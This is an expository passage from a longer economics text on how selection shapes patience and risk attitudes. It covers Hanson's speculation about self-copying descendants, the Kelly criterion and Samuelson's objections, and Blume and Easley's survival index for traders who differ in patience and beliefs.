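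Those percentages hold only if the model is right about the past, and there are reasons for doubt:

- **The size of the fertility effect.** In the model, a ρ that is one point lower brings about 28% more descendants per generation. The surveys support a positive link between patience and family size, which is a much weaker claim.
- **The starting point.** A very impatient dynasty that was common in 1300 would have almost no members today, so modern data can't show how many there were. The model fills the gap by assuming that discount factors follow a particular bell-like curve, and much of the estimated impatience of 1300 comes from the shape of that curve.
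- **Inheritance.** Small random changes between parent and child would speed selection up, because the patient exceptions multiply. A strong tendency for children to drift back towards the average would slow it down. Stefanski and Trew found no evidence that would settle how strong this tendency is.

They also consider other causes. People who expect to live longer have more reason to save, but life expectancy barely changed until the nineteenth century, and in their model it accounts for less than half a percentage point of the fall. Even if people become more patient as they get richer, consumption rose too late to explain the pattern. They report that changes in risk and in attitudes to risk can't explain it either. For recent decades, other economists have pointed to slower growth, greater risk and ageing populations.

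They also cite the rise in investment as a share of income in England between 1300 and 1800, which was about as large as one version of the model predicts. This is limited support, because anything that made people more willing to save would also have raised investment. English wills from 1585 to 1638 show that richer men left more surviving children. This fits the model, but the same pattern would appear if wealth helped children survive and patience played no part.

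Rising patience among farmers can be consistent with impatience among foragers. A farmer can clear land, store grain and leave both to his children, so waiting helps his descendants more than it could help a forager's. Amundsen and Skonhoft, in *Impatience to Consume and Population Growth in a Simple Agrarian Economy*, find that farming communities more willing to invest in new land end up with larger populations. Selection may therefore have begun to favour more patience once people took up farming, and may not yet have reached a new equilibrium.

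### Descendants who are exact copies

The economist Robin Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, a post to an internet mailing list, asked what would happen if sexual reproduction lost its importance. He started from the discount of a half per generation, which he credited to Hansson and Stuart although it is Rogers's result. He reasoned that this discount comes from sexual reproduction, so beings that copied themselves would have a longer time horizon and should eventually win out. He expected "a future of very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians update their beliefs by the rules of probability). In follow-up messages he added that the same analysis should hold for clones, designed offspring and immortals, and that growth would be as fast as possible, with correspondingly high interest rates.

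He returned to the subject in *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences* (Hanson, 2003), relying on a paper by Blume and Easley about markets. If selection determines our descendants' preferences, he wrote, the paper suggests that they will not discount future consumption. That argument doesn't involve genes, so Robson and Szentes's criticisms don't apply to it. But markets can only select among existing traders, so one of them must already have a ρ of zero and pass it on with their wealth. Blume and Easley also warn that the result can fail when traders can't bet on every possible event.

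The 1997 argument is more vulnerable because it assumes that sexual reproduction causes people's impatience. If Robson and colleagues are right that sexual reproduction may increase patience, switching to exact copies could make descendants less patient.

Mortality and population growth would also still matter. With exact copies, Rogers's formula gives an interest rate equal to the growth rate. If a population of copies grew by 20% a year, a resource that arrived a year late would be worth 18% less, so the copies would not look patient to an outside observer. Exact copying would remove only the discount above the growth rate. By Ramsey's rule, a lineage with log utility that earns 20% a year and increases its total consumption by 20% a year has a ρ of zero.

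Hanson argued that death makes no difference if someone with the same essential characteristics takes the dead person's place. That holds if a copy inherits everything. If the resources are lost when their owner dies, as a forager's future children are, the discount for mortality remains, even for beings who never age. Long lives would weaken the effect of sexual reproduction, though. By Rogers's formula, if parents were 289 years old on average when their children were born, the discount for sharing genes would be only 0.24% a year.

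Peter McCluskey (1997), in *Re: Evolved Preferences*, questioned whether exact copying would take over. He pointed out that organisms have always been able to reproduce without sex, and that many evolved sex despite its disadvantages because it helps them adapt. He also wondered whether someone with a thousand copies of himself would value another copy more than a second, unique child. Hanson replied that sex had been the only good way to exchange information about how to build better organisms. People can now exchange ideas directly, and he expected AIs and uploads, which are human minds running as software, to buy and sell designs for their own components. He also argued that people can now make long-term investments besides children, so the advantage of asexual reproduction for investment matters more than it used to.

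If they do trade components, however, their descendants may not be exact copies. Hanson expected asexual beings to change during their lives, so that their grandchildren could be very different from them. Selection depends on whether the saving rule itself gets passed on. Hanson made a similar point about memes, ideas that spread from person to person. If a meme has only a 10% chance of reaching the future host who would benefit from a sacrifice today, selection should make it more impatient than a gene, which has a 50% chance of being in each child. When copying is frequent, even a small chance of losing the rule each time leads to a high discount rate. If a new version replaced the old one every year and had a 90% chance of keeping its saving rule, the same arithmetic would give a discount rate of 10.5% a year, nearly twice what Robson and Robalino derived for foragers.

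## Betting: the Kelly criterion and the case for log utility

Two equally patient people can end up with very different fortunes if one gambles more boldly than the other. Ramsey's savers knew what return they would earn, but investors and gamblers know the odds at best and have to decide how much of their wealth to risk. If they reinvest their winnings, their wealth grows fastest in the long run when they bet as an agent with log utility would.

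### Wealth that multiplies

Suppose a woman can bet at even money on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In every round she stakes the same fraction f of her wealth on heads. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so after W wins and L losses each pound she started with has become

(1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L.

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Dividing by the number of rounds, n, gives her average growth rate per round:

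(W/n) ln(1 + f) + (L/n) ln(1 − f).

By the law of large numbers, W/n approaches 0.6 and L/n approaches 0.4 as she goes on playing. Her long-run growth rate is therefore almost certain to be

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

This is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. For an even-money bet with a probability p of winning above one half, the best fraction is 2p − 1. If she stakes 20%, her wealth grows by about 2% a round and doubles about every 34 rounds.

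The Kelly criterion, the rule of betting to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956). John Kelly, who worked on communication at Bell Labs, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results before anyone else hears them. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler stakes everything and doubles his money each time. If it is sometimes wrong, his maximum growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. A wire that is right 60% of the time transmits 0.029 bits per game, which is the 2% growth rate in different units.

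A risk-neutral bettor instead stakes everything in every round, because each pound she stakes returns £1.20 on average. Her expected wealth after n rounds is 1.2^n times what she started with, or 38 times after 20 rounds. But a single loss leaves her with nothing, so that average comes entirely from the 0.6^20 chance, about 1 in 27,000, that she wins all 20 rounds and multiplies her money by more than a million. The Kelly bettor's expected wealth after 20 rounds is only 2.2 times its starting level, but with 12 wins, the most likely number, she has 1.5 times what she started with.

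A range of attitudes lies between these two. A bettor with relative risk aversion γ who maximises expected utility chooses f so that (1 + f)/(1 − f) equals 1.5^(1/γ), where 1.5 is the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4.

| Relative risk aversion γ | Stake | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk neutral) | 100% | ruin |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.1% |
| 1 (log utility) | 20% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 4% | 0.7% |

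Staking half the Kelly amount still gives three quarters of the growth, while staking double gives none. If someone bets 40% of her wealth every round, which is double the Kelly amount here, her wealth almost surely shrinks towards zero even though its expected value rises by 8% a round.

If all five people in the table bet on the same tosses, the one with log utility ends up with nearly all of their combined wealth. The outcome again depends on how people bet, rather than on their preferences or beliefs. A bettor with γ = 2 who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 69% of the time also stakes 20%, so she keeps pace with the log bettor because her caution and optimism cancel out.

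Kelly used logarithms because they add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. He did not argue that people value money logarithmically. He wrote that if a gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, the gambler should maximise his expected winnings on each bet, and would almost surely get ahead of anyone who divided the dollar differently. Risk neutrality can also do well when an owner spreads resources over many separate bets at once, since the total then stays close to its average.

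### What Breiman proved

Kelly compared his gambler only with others who stake fixed fractions. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Breiman allowed rivals to use any strategy, including ones that change with past results. The ratio of a rival's wealth to the log-optimal bettor's almost surely converges to a finite limit, and the expected value of that limit is no more than the starting ratio. If the rival's betting does not approach the log-optimal strategy over time, the limit is zero, so the log-optimal bettor's share of their combined wealth approaches 100%.

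Breiman also proved that the Kelly bettor reaches very large targets sooner, on average, than anyone else. Another strategy may be quicker for a modest target, but the average number of rounds it saves never exceeds a fixed limit, whatever the target. Someone who needs a certain sum by a certain round should bet differently. In coin tossing, though, the difference between her probability of success and the Kelly bettor's shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

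These theorems don't establish how long the long run is. Suppose one person stakes 20% of their wealth on each toss of the 60% coin and another stakes 10%. The first is ahead only when more than about 57.5% of the tosses have come up heads. The chance of that is roughly 70% after 100 rounds and takes about 1,050 rounds to reach 95%, which is 20 years at one bet a week. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* similarly finds that the log strategy can take a very long time to pull ahead in business ventures and undiversified speculation in shares. When risk is low, a moderate number of plays can be enough.

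### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that none of this is a reason to adopt log utility. In the reprinted article *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson (2011) concedes that as the number of bets grows, the log bettor becomes almost certain to "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". But he denies that being almost sure to finish richer makes a strategy better for everyone.

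The other article, Samuelson's *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (2011), gives the reason. Unless γ is 1, the log strategy is not the best one for any number of rounds and never becomes a good approximation to the best one.

The 60% coin makes this concrete. A bettor with γ = 2 values wealth w at −1/w, so she wants the expected value of 1/w to be as low as possible. If she stakes 20%, a win divides 1/w by 1.2 and a loss divides it by 0.8. Each round therefore multiplies its expected value by

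0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1.

She values betting the Kelly stake exactly as much as not betting, whether she plays ten rounds or ten thousand. Over ten thousand rounds she is almost certain to end up very rich, but the rare long runs of losses are so bad for her that they cancel out the benefit. Staking 10% is worth as much to her as a guaranteed gain of 1% a round.

In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) defends the criterion as a tool for investors but accepts that Samuelson's points are correct in theory. He illustrates one of them with a simulation from 1986. A bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each of which returns $1.14 per dollar on average. In 1,000 runs, Kelly betting produced a median final wealth of $17,269 and a maximum of $483,883. The bettor lost money in 130 runs and finished with $18 in the worst one. Staking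 half as much reduced the median to $8,043 and the number of losing runs to 46. Ziemba says Samuelson thought half-Kelly betting, or the utility function −1/w, fitted people's behaviour better.

The dispute mixes two claims. The first is that people who bet as if they had log utility will end up with nearly all the wealth, and the second is that everyone should therefore bet that way. Samuelson rejected only the second. Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé (2008), in *Evolutionary Finance*, agree that people should maximise their own utility, but they point out that an outside observer can use Kelly's results to predict which strategies will win. The bettor with γ = 2, like an impatient owner whose share of the capital falls towards zero, could copy the winner but prefers not to.

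Some writers still think that growth should settle the question. According to *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, when Daniel Bernoulli proposed log utility in the eighteenth century, he unintentionally replaced the average over possible outcomes with the growth rate that one gambler experiences over time. The paper also argues that people can use the freedom to choose any utility function to justify recklessness. This explains well why logarithms appear in repeated gambles, but it does not answer the example above, because the bettor with γ = 2 is more cautious than a Kelly bettor and has made no mistake about growth.

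A different measure of success can also lead to a very different stake. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* penalises fluctuations by dividing average log growth by its standard deviation. For the same 60% bet, the best stake by this measure is zero. An agent who staked nothing would never lose money, but her share of total wealth would shrink towards zero if anyone else were betting sensibly.

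### Bettors who set each other's odds

Breiman's gambler has an infinitely wealthy friend who matches any bet. In a market, a bettor's winnings come from the other bettors, and the wealthier ones move the odds. Blume and Easley modeled such a market in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), assuming that every trader reinvests the same fraction of her wealth.

Suppose traders can buy two kinds of ticket. One pays £1 if the coin lands heads and the other pays £1 if it lands tails. Ann puts 60% of her money into heads tickets and 40% into tails tickets, while Bob splits his money equally. If they start with equal wealth, a heads ticket costs 55p, the average of 60 and 50, and a tails ticket costs 45p. When the coin lands heads, Ann's wealth is multiplied by 0.60/0.55 and Bob's by 0.50/0.55. The ratio of her wealth to his therefore rises by a factor of 0.60/0.50, and the price of the ticket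 has dropped out. When the coin lands tails, the ratio changes by a factor of 0.40/0.50. Over many rounds it grows at

0.6 ln(1.2) + 0.4 ln(0.8),

or 2% a round. This is the Kelly bettor's growth rate again, because staking 20% on heads at even money has the same effect as putting 60% on heads and 40% on tails.

Economists call this "betting one's beliefs": a trader divides her money between the outcomes in proportion to how likely she thinks they are. A trader with log utility does so whatever the odds. If the true probabilities are p and hers are q, she loses ground to a perfectly accurate trader at a rate equal to the relative entropy,

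Σ p ln(p/q),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. It is zero if q = p and positive otherwise. Bob, who in effect believes in a fair coin, loses 2.0% a round to Ann. Someone who thought heads had a 65% chance would lose only 0.5% a round to her, so he would take over the market if Ann were not in it.

*Market Selection and Survival of Investment Strategies* (Amir, Evstigneev and colleagues, 2002) restates Blume and Easley's conclusion. If one trader bets according to the true probabilities and all the others use different fixed rules, she eventually has all the wealth. As her share grows, the price of a heads ticket approaches its correct value, 60p. Her wealth then stops growing because the other traders have none left for her to win.

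Accurate beliefs do not guarantee survival, however. A risk-neutral trader who knew the true odds would put everything into heads tickets at 55p, and the first tails would wipe her out. Because of cases like this, Blume and Easley concluded that markets need not favour rational people with correct beliefs.

The assumption about saving matters just as much. Evstigneev and colleagues show that when traders reinvest different fractions of their wealth, the effect of saving on relative growth adds to or subtracts from the effect of betting. If Ann spent 3% of her wealth each round and Bob spent nothing, her wealth would fall relative to his by about 1% a round despite her better bets. When traders choose how much to save, their risk attitudes affect saving as well as betting, and in some markets the two effects cancel, so risk attitudes have no effect on the outcome.

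### Assets that pay out in many circumstances

Unlike a ticket that pays only if one outcome occurs, a real share pays something in most years, and there are more possible futures than shares to bet on them with. Prices then no longer cancel out when we compare two investors, so a strategy's success depends on what other investors do.

Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé found a rule that survives in such markets. They work in evolutionary finance, which models investors by their strategies alone, without assumptions about utility. Under their rule, an investor divides her money in proportion to each asset's expected share of total payouts. Suppose the only assets are an orchard and a vineyard. The orchard provides 80% of payouts in wet years (probability 0.5), 50% in ordinary years (0.3) and 20% in dry years (0.2). Its expected share is 59%, so she puts 59% of her money into the orchard and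 41% into the vineyard, whatever they cost.

Once she has nearly all the wealth, her choices set the prices. At those prices, every portfolio has the same average return as the market. A newcomer who holds a different portfolio gets that average return with added fluctuations, which lower the growth rate, so the newcomer's share of wealth shrinks.

In the original result, every investor follows a fixed rule and each year's conditions are independent of the last. Amir and colleagues let investors respond to past events and let this year's conditions affect the probabilities for next year. The investor must now use the expected payouts given current conditions. She still ends up with all the wealth unless a rival buys the market portfolio, holding every asset in proportion to its total value. That rival keeps a constant share of the wealth and can't be driven out. The rule wins outright only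 if its portfolio keeps differing from the market's.

An investor who holds what everyone else holds on average can therefore survive without log utility or any opinion about probabilities, but she will never dominate.

The proofs assume that investors cannot sell short and that assets pay out once and then expire. With lasting assets such as shares, investors also gain or lose when prices change. Evstigneev and colleagues report some evidence for their approach in that setting too, and they liken their rule to the old practice of choosing shares by their dividends.

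### Betting for a larger share

An investor trying to maximise her share of wealth often should not use the Kelly criterion, even though selection acts on shares of wealth. *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion* (Lo, Orr and Zhang, 2018) studies two investors who divide their money between two assets. One keeps to a fixed division, and the other chooses hers to maximise her expected share of their combined wealth after a given number of periods.

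If an investor's rival follows Kelly, she should too. If the rival takes slightly more or less risk than Kelly, she should depart from Kelly in the same direction as the rival if she starts out richer, and in the opposite direction if she starts out poorer. If they start with equal wealth, she should stay very close to Kelly.

An investor with 20% of the wealth has a quarter as much as her rival. If that ratio doubles, her share rises by 13 percentage points, but if it halves, her share falls by only 9. She therefore gains from making the outcome more uncertain, which she can do by betting differently from her rival. An investor with 80% would gain only 9 points if the ratio doubled and lose 13 if it halved, so she protects her lead by betting more like her rival.

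In one example, a risky asset either doubles or halves with equal probability, while a safe asset keeps its value. The Kelly investor puts half her money into each. Lo and colleagues calculated the best response to various rivals over up to 101 periods and found that it does not approach the Kelly split as the horizon grows. This is compatible with Breiman's theorem, because any split that makes an investor's wealth grow faster than her rival's eventually brings her share to 100%, so a range of splits are equally good in the limit. At any finite date, the best split still depends on the chance that she is not yet far enough ahead.

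These calculations hold the rival's strategy fixed. If both investors can adjust, both using Kelly is an equilibrium, since neither can increase her expected share by switching while the other stays with it.

### Short games and the risk of ruin

Over a short game, a rival can beat the Kelly bettor more often than not. In a single round with the 60% coin, someone who stakes 21% instead of 20% finishes ahead whenever the coin lands heads, though only by a penny for every pound of starting wealth. The information theorists Robert Bell and Thomas Cover removed this advantage by letting each player first exchange her starting wealth for a random amount with the same average. A small lead then has little effect on who wins, and they proved that the log-optimal strategy is optimal in the game of finishing ahead, whatever the number of rounds.

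Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, apply this idea to lineages of organisms. A lineage "bets" by producing some individuals suited to one environment and some suited to another, before either arrives. It succeeds if it outgrows its rival by a given date without first falling below the size at which it dies out. With no risk of extinction, the log-optimal strategy is the equilibrium over any time horizon. But if the rival's strategy isn't log-optimal, a different strategy may have the best chance of outgrowing it by that date. A population that starts far from the log-optimal strategy could therefore go through a succession of invaders.

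In theory, a Kelly bettor never goes broke, because she never stakes all her money, but she can lose most of it. In the game with the 60% coin, the expected value of 1/w, where w is her wealth, stays at its starting level. If her wealth falls to a tenth, 1/w is ten times higher, so the probability of this can't exceed 10%. It is actually between 8% and 10%. For someone who stakes half as much, it is below 0.1%. The smaller stake gives up a quarter of the growth, but it avoids nearly all the risk of ruin when a tenth of the original wealth is too little to carry on with, for example because a firm needs a minimum of capital or a small population cannot recover.

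In Tal and Tran's simulations, the log-optimal strategy remains the equilibrium when extinction thresholds are low. Higher thresholds can shift the equilibrium away from that strategy, create several equilibria or leave none.

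## Trading: how markets weigh accurate beliefs against patience

A trader who knows the true odds can still go broke by betting too boldly, at least when everyone reinvests the same fraction of their wealth. The outcome can differ when traders also choose how much to save. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that if such traders share the same discount factor, accurate forecasters prosper most and inaccurate ones are driven out of the market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, allowed discount factors to differ and proved that survival depends only on traders' discount factors and beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk.

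The theorem assumes complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible event at every date. It also assumes that total resources neither grow without bound nor shrink to zero, and that traders live for ever, maximise expected utility, and find an extra unit of consumption ever more valuable as their consumption approaches zero. This last assumption excludes the risk-neutral trader who stakes everything on one outcome, but it allows any constant relative risk aversion γ above zero. The theorem can fail if resources grow or some bets are unavailable.

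### A market that updates like a Bayesian

Blume and Easley illustrate the theorem with traders who have log utility and the same discount factor β. Each trader spends a fraction 1 − β of her wealth every period and divides the rest among bets in proportion to the probabilities she assigns to the outcomes. Ann and Bob bet this way when she gave heads a 60% chance and he gave it 50%. Leaving interest aside, the price of a heads ticket is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. It was 55p when they were equally rich, and would be 58p if Ann had 80% of the wealth.

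If Ann and Bob start with equal wealth and the coin lands heads, Ann's share rises from 50% to 54.5%, which is 50% multiplied by 0.60/0.55. Suppose an onlooker starts out thinking the coin is equally likely to have a 60% or a 50% chance of heads. After one head, Bayes' rule tells her to give the 60% theory a probability of 54.5%, the same as Ann's share. Although Ann and Bob never change their beliefs, their wealth shares continue to match the onlooker's probabilities for the two theories after every later toss, and the price of a heads ticket always equals the probability she would give to heads.

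A Bayesian who considers only wrong theories ends up believing the one closest to the truth. Similarly, this market's prices cannot be more accurate in the long run than its most accurate trader, and they can become less accurate than they were at the start. Suppose the coin is fair and two equally rich traders put the chance of heads at 41% and 60%. A heads ticket costs 50.5p at first, close to the correct price of 50p. But the first trader is slightly closer to the truth, so she eventually owns everything and the price settles at 41p. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* explains that when a market selects the most accurate trader, it loses the accuracy it could have gained from balancing opposite biases.

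The measure of closeness is again relative entropy, the rate at which a mistaken log bettor's wealth falls behind an accurate one's. For a fair coin, it is 0.005 for a trader who thinks heads has a 55% chance, 0.020 at 60% and 0.087 at 70%, so doubling a small error roughly quadruples the relative entropy.

### The survival index

When traders also differ in patience, their fate depends on a survival index:

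ln β − Σ p ln(p/q).

Since ln β = −ρ, the index equals −ρ minus the relative entropy, where ρ is the discount rate. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. If everyone has correct beliefs, the relative entropy is zero and the most patient trader wins, as in Ramsey's economy. The most accurate trader wins when all are equally patient, as Cootner expected.

Suppose the coin is fair. Trader A knows this and has a β of 0.95. Trader B thinks heads has a 60% chance and has a β of 0.98. Their indices are

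A: ln 0.95 − 0 = −0.051,

B: ln 0.98 − 0.020 = −0.041.

So the patient but mistaken trader wins. If both have log utility, A's wealth relative to B's halves about every 65 periods on average. Because of luck, A still has nearly one chance in three of having gained on B after 65 periods, and it takes about 1,000 periods for that chance to fall to 5%. In the long run, a heads ticket costs 60p although it is worth 50p. B would still win if she thought heads had a 62% chance.

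To see where the index comes from, consider how a trader spreads her spending over all the possible sequences of tosses. One more unit of consumption after a particular sequence of t tosses is worth β^t × q(sequence) × u′(c) to her today. Here q(sequence) is the probability she gives to that sequence, and u′(c) is her marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption when she already has c. She buys consumption after each sequence until this value is proportional to its price. A and B face the same prices, so dividing A's condition by B's removes the price:

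u′(c_A)/u′(c_B) = K × (β_B/β_A)^t × q_B(sequence)/q_A(sequence),

where K is a constant that depends on how rich they were at the start.

If we take the logarithm of both sides and divide by t, the term in K shrinks toward zero as t grows. The discount factors contribute ln β_B − ln β_A, and by the law of large numbers, the probabilities contribute A's relative entropy minus B's. Their sum is B's index minus A's, or 0.011, so the ratio of marginal utilities grows without limit, by about 1.1% a period.

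The ratio of A's marginal utility to B's can grow without limit only if A's rises without limit or B's falls to zero. B's can't fall to zero, because the economy's bounded resources limit her consumption. A's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if her consumption goes to zero.

Blume and Easley's dictionary entry, *Market Competition and Selection*, gives a more intuitive reason why accuracy helps. Someone who is sure that a coin has a 60% chance of heads gives zero probability to any future in which heads comes up half the time in the long run. She will sell all her consumption in such futures to someone who thinks they are possible. If the coin is fair, one of those futures occurs, and she has nothing left to consume. B avoids this because A is so impatient that she has sold even more of her distant consumption for consumption today.

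The balance between patience and accuracy also depends on how often people can bet. If the example's single toss per period happens once a year, B's patience gives her an advantage of 3.1% a year and her mistake costs her 2.0%. With weekly tosses and the same annual discount rates, her patience would still be worth 3.1% a year, but her mistake would cost her 2.0% a week. A would then win easily, and B could survive only if her estimate of the chance of heads were within about two percentage points of the truth. In active markets, errors about frequent events should therefore reduce traders' wealth much more than errors about rare ones.

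### Why risk aversion drops out

In the derivation, γ affects only the shape of marginal utility, which rises without limit only if consumption goes to zero, whatever the value of γ. But γ does change how people bet, and when saving rates are fixed, a bold trader who knows the odds can lose to a mistaken one. *Survival in Speculative Markets* (Dindo, 2019) explains the difference by separating a trader's betting from her saving.

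Suppose nearly all the wealth in an economy belongs to traders who think a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, so a heads ticket costs 60p. Total resources are constant and everyone has a β of 0.95. A newcomer with very little wealth knows the coin is fair. The table shows the average growth of the newcomer's wealth per period at different levels of risk aversion. Following Dindo's distinction, it splits this growth into what newcomers gain from their bets and what they gain or lose by saving more or less than 95% of their wealth.

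| Relative risk aversion γ | Part of savings placed on heads | Wealth saved | Growth from betting | Growth from saving | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 1 (log utility) | 50% | 95.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 55% | 94.5% | 1.5% | −0.5% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 58% | 94.7% | 0.7% | −0.3% | 0.4% |

The newcomer with γ = 0.5 bets so heavily on tails that she gains nothing from her bets on average. If she had to save 95% like everyone else, she would only keep her share of wealth, and someone bolder would lose share despite knowing the odds. But she saves 99%, because tails tickets are underpriced, so future consumption looks cheap to her, and she is very willing to postpone spending. Cautious newcomers instead spend some of their expected gain straight away, but not enough to cancel it.

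In every row, total growth equals the relative entropy of the other traders' beliefs, 0.020, divided by γ. Risk aversion therefore affects how fast the newcomer's wealth grows, but not whether it grows. The same is true of A and B. If both had γ = 2 instead of log utility, A's consumption relative to B's would halve in about 130 periods instead of 65.

The two effects offset each other because, in this utility function, γ determines both how boldly a trader bets and how readily she shifts consumption over time. Dindo shows that the result can fail if even one trader has preferences that separate the two. Traders with different beliefs may survive together, or the one with correct beliefs may vanish. So how far the theorem applies to real people depends partly on how closely their caution is tied to their willingness to shift consumption over time.

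Risk attitudes do affect the outcome in the model of *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (2023). The beliefs that prevail in the long run are most accurate if traders have log utility. If traders are risk neutral, wealth ends up with people who are too pessimistic, and if they are more cautious than log utility implies, it ends up with people who are too optimistic. In both cases, the mistaken belief partly offsets their tendency to take too much or too little risk, as when optimism led the cautious bettor to stake the Kelly amount.

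Even where the theorem holds, risk aversion can change the order in which the losing traders vanish. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, gives an example with a fair coin and equally patient traders. The first trader has log utility and thinks heads has a 60% chance. The second has risk aversion of γ = 5 and thinks heads has a 70% chance. If they trade only with each other, the first takes all the wealth. If a third trader with correct beliefs joins them, both vanish, the first faster than the second. The first trader's consumption shrinks by 2.0% a period. The second's shrinks by only 1.7%, because her greater risk aversion divides the 8.7% rate implied by her larger error by 5.

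### Traders who learn

Traders who update their beliefs can see their share of wealth shrink toward zero even if they eventually learn the truth. Suppose Carol knows that a coin is fair, while Dan starts out thinking that every possible bias is equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. They have log utility and the same discount factor, so the ratio of Dan's wealth to Carol's changes in proportion to the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the tosses that occurred. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the wealth ratio is 12% of its starting value. After 10,000 tosses with 5,000 heads, it is 1.3%. Dan's beliefs are almost perfect by then, but he never recovers the wealth he lost while learning.

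Blume and Easley find that markets favour Bayesians who consider the truth possible over comparable traders who don't use Bayes' rule, and favour Bayesians who have fewer unknown quantities to estimate. Their later survey reports that if two equally patient traders both learn the truth but one has an extra quantity to estimate, that trader's relative wealth falls roughly in proportion to 1/√t, or by a factor of ten each time t (time) rises a hundredfold. Any lasting difference in patience would outweigh this, because it changes relative wealth exponentially. The survival index doesn't reflect the loss from learning, because that loss averages out to zero per period.

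Copying successful traders is a worse way to learn. In one of Massari's examples, two traders with log utility give heads a probability of one third and two thirds respectively. A third trader, the imitator, adopts the beliefs of whichever of them is richer, or the average of their beliefs when they are equally rich. Suppose the coin alternates between heads and tails. The imitator gives the first head a probability of one half. The trader who favoured heads is now richer, so the imitator adopts that trader's beliefs and gives the next toss, a tail, a probability of only one third. Over these two tosses, the imitator's wealth falls by a quarter relative to that of each of the other traders, and the same happens over every later pair. If the coin is random and fair, the lead changes less regularly but never stops changing, and the imitator's share of wealth still shrinks towards zero.

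This example also exposed a flaw in the 2006 paper. One of its tests adds up the expected accuracy of each trader's forecast for the next toss. With a fair coin, the copycat's forecasts are never less accurate than the other traders', and they are more accurate whenever the two are level, so the test implies that she takes over the market. Massari's *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2013) had already raised a problem with that test. His later paper compares each trader with a Bayesian mixture of everyone's beliefs rather than with one rival at a time. For equally patient traders, this comparison determines exactly who vanishes.

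### Ties between traders

The index does not determine the outcome when two traders tie for the highest value. Suppose a coin is fair and two equally patient traders with log utility put the chance of heads at 40% and 60%. Each toss multiplies or divides the ratio of their wealth by 1.5, with equal probability. The ratio is no more likely to rise than fall, but over time it reaches more and more extreme values in both directions. Each trader therefore keeps going from owning nearly everything to owning almost nothing and back. The price of a ticket paying £1 on heads keeps moving between nearly 40p and nearly 60p, and never settles at the correct 50p, even though that is the average of the two traders' beliefs.

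Even a trader with the highest index can vanish when there are four or more possible outcomes. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, consider a trader whose beliefs lie between those of others with the same index. She might, for example, know the true odds but be somewhat less patient than the mistaken traders around her. She does well only when each outcome has come up almost exactly as often as the true odds imply, because any large deviation favours one of the mistaken traders. With two or three possible outcomes, such balanced moments keep recurring, though ever more rarely, so she survives but usually owns very little. With four or more, they eventually stop and she vanishes. Prices may then stay away from the true odds permanently. Such cases require traders to have exactly equal indices, which would be a coincidence among people who differ in both patience and beliefs.

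Risk attitudes can decide the outcome if a trader takes her beliefs from prices. Massari adds such a trader to markets in which the lead keeps changing between others with distinct beliefs. Everyone has the same β and γ, and total resources are constant. The added trader takes over if γ is above 1, survives without dominating if it is 1, and vanishes if it is below 1. This happens because of the saving behaviour in the table. When γ is above 1, traders who think they see bargains save less than they otherwise would. She never sees any, so she saves more than they do. This is consistent with the theorem because everyone's risk attitudes affect prices and therefore her beliefs.

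### Influence on prices after a trader vanishes

Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that in economies with bounded resources, a trader's beliefs stop affecting prices as her share of consumption goes to zero. But in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (Majumdar, 2026), total output grows and fluctuates without bounds, and an investor who has lost nearly everything can still affect the prices of payments far in the future.

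The model has two investors with the same discount rate and the same γ. The first forecasts growth correctly, while the second's forecast is wrong by an amount that changes over time. Majumdar adds up the second investor's errors in two ways. Total disagreement is the sum of their squares, so it can only rise. Net disagreement is the sum of the errors themselves, so optimism in one year can cancel pessimism in another. The second investor's share of consumption goes to zero if and only if total disagreement grows without limit. A higher γ slows this down but does not prevent it.

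Net disagreement determines how much weight a pessimist's forecast has in the price of a bond that pays one unit of consumption at a future date. That payment is worth most if output is low. The pessimist thinks low output is likely, so she values the bond highly and buys consumption for that case. Her forecast can therefore affect the bond's price even if she will almost certainly consume next to nothing when it pays out.

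In one example, the mistaken investor has log utility, starts with 5% of consumption, and alternately overestimates and underestimates growth by up to 4.5 percentage points over a 20-year cycle. By Majumdar's formula, her consumption relative to the other investor's halves about every 31 years on average. Yet as the payment date gets later, her weight in today's bond prices keeps moving between about 4.4% and 5.7% without settling. The yield on very long bonds approaches the level the accurate investor would set alone, so it doesn't reveal her continuing effect on prices.

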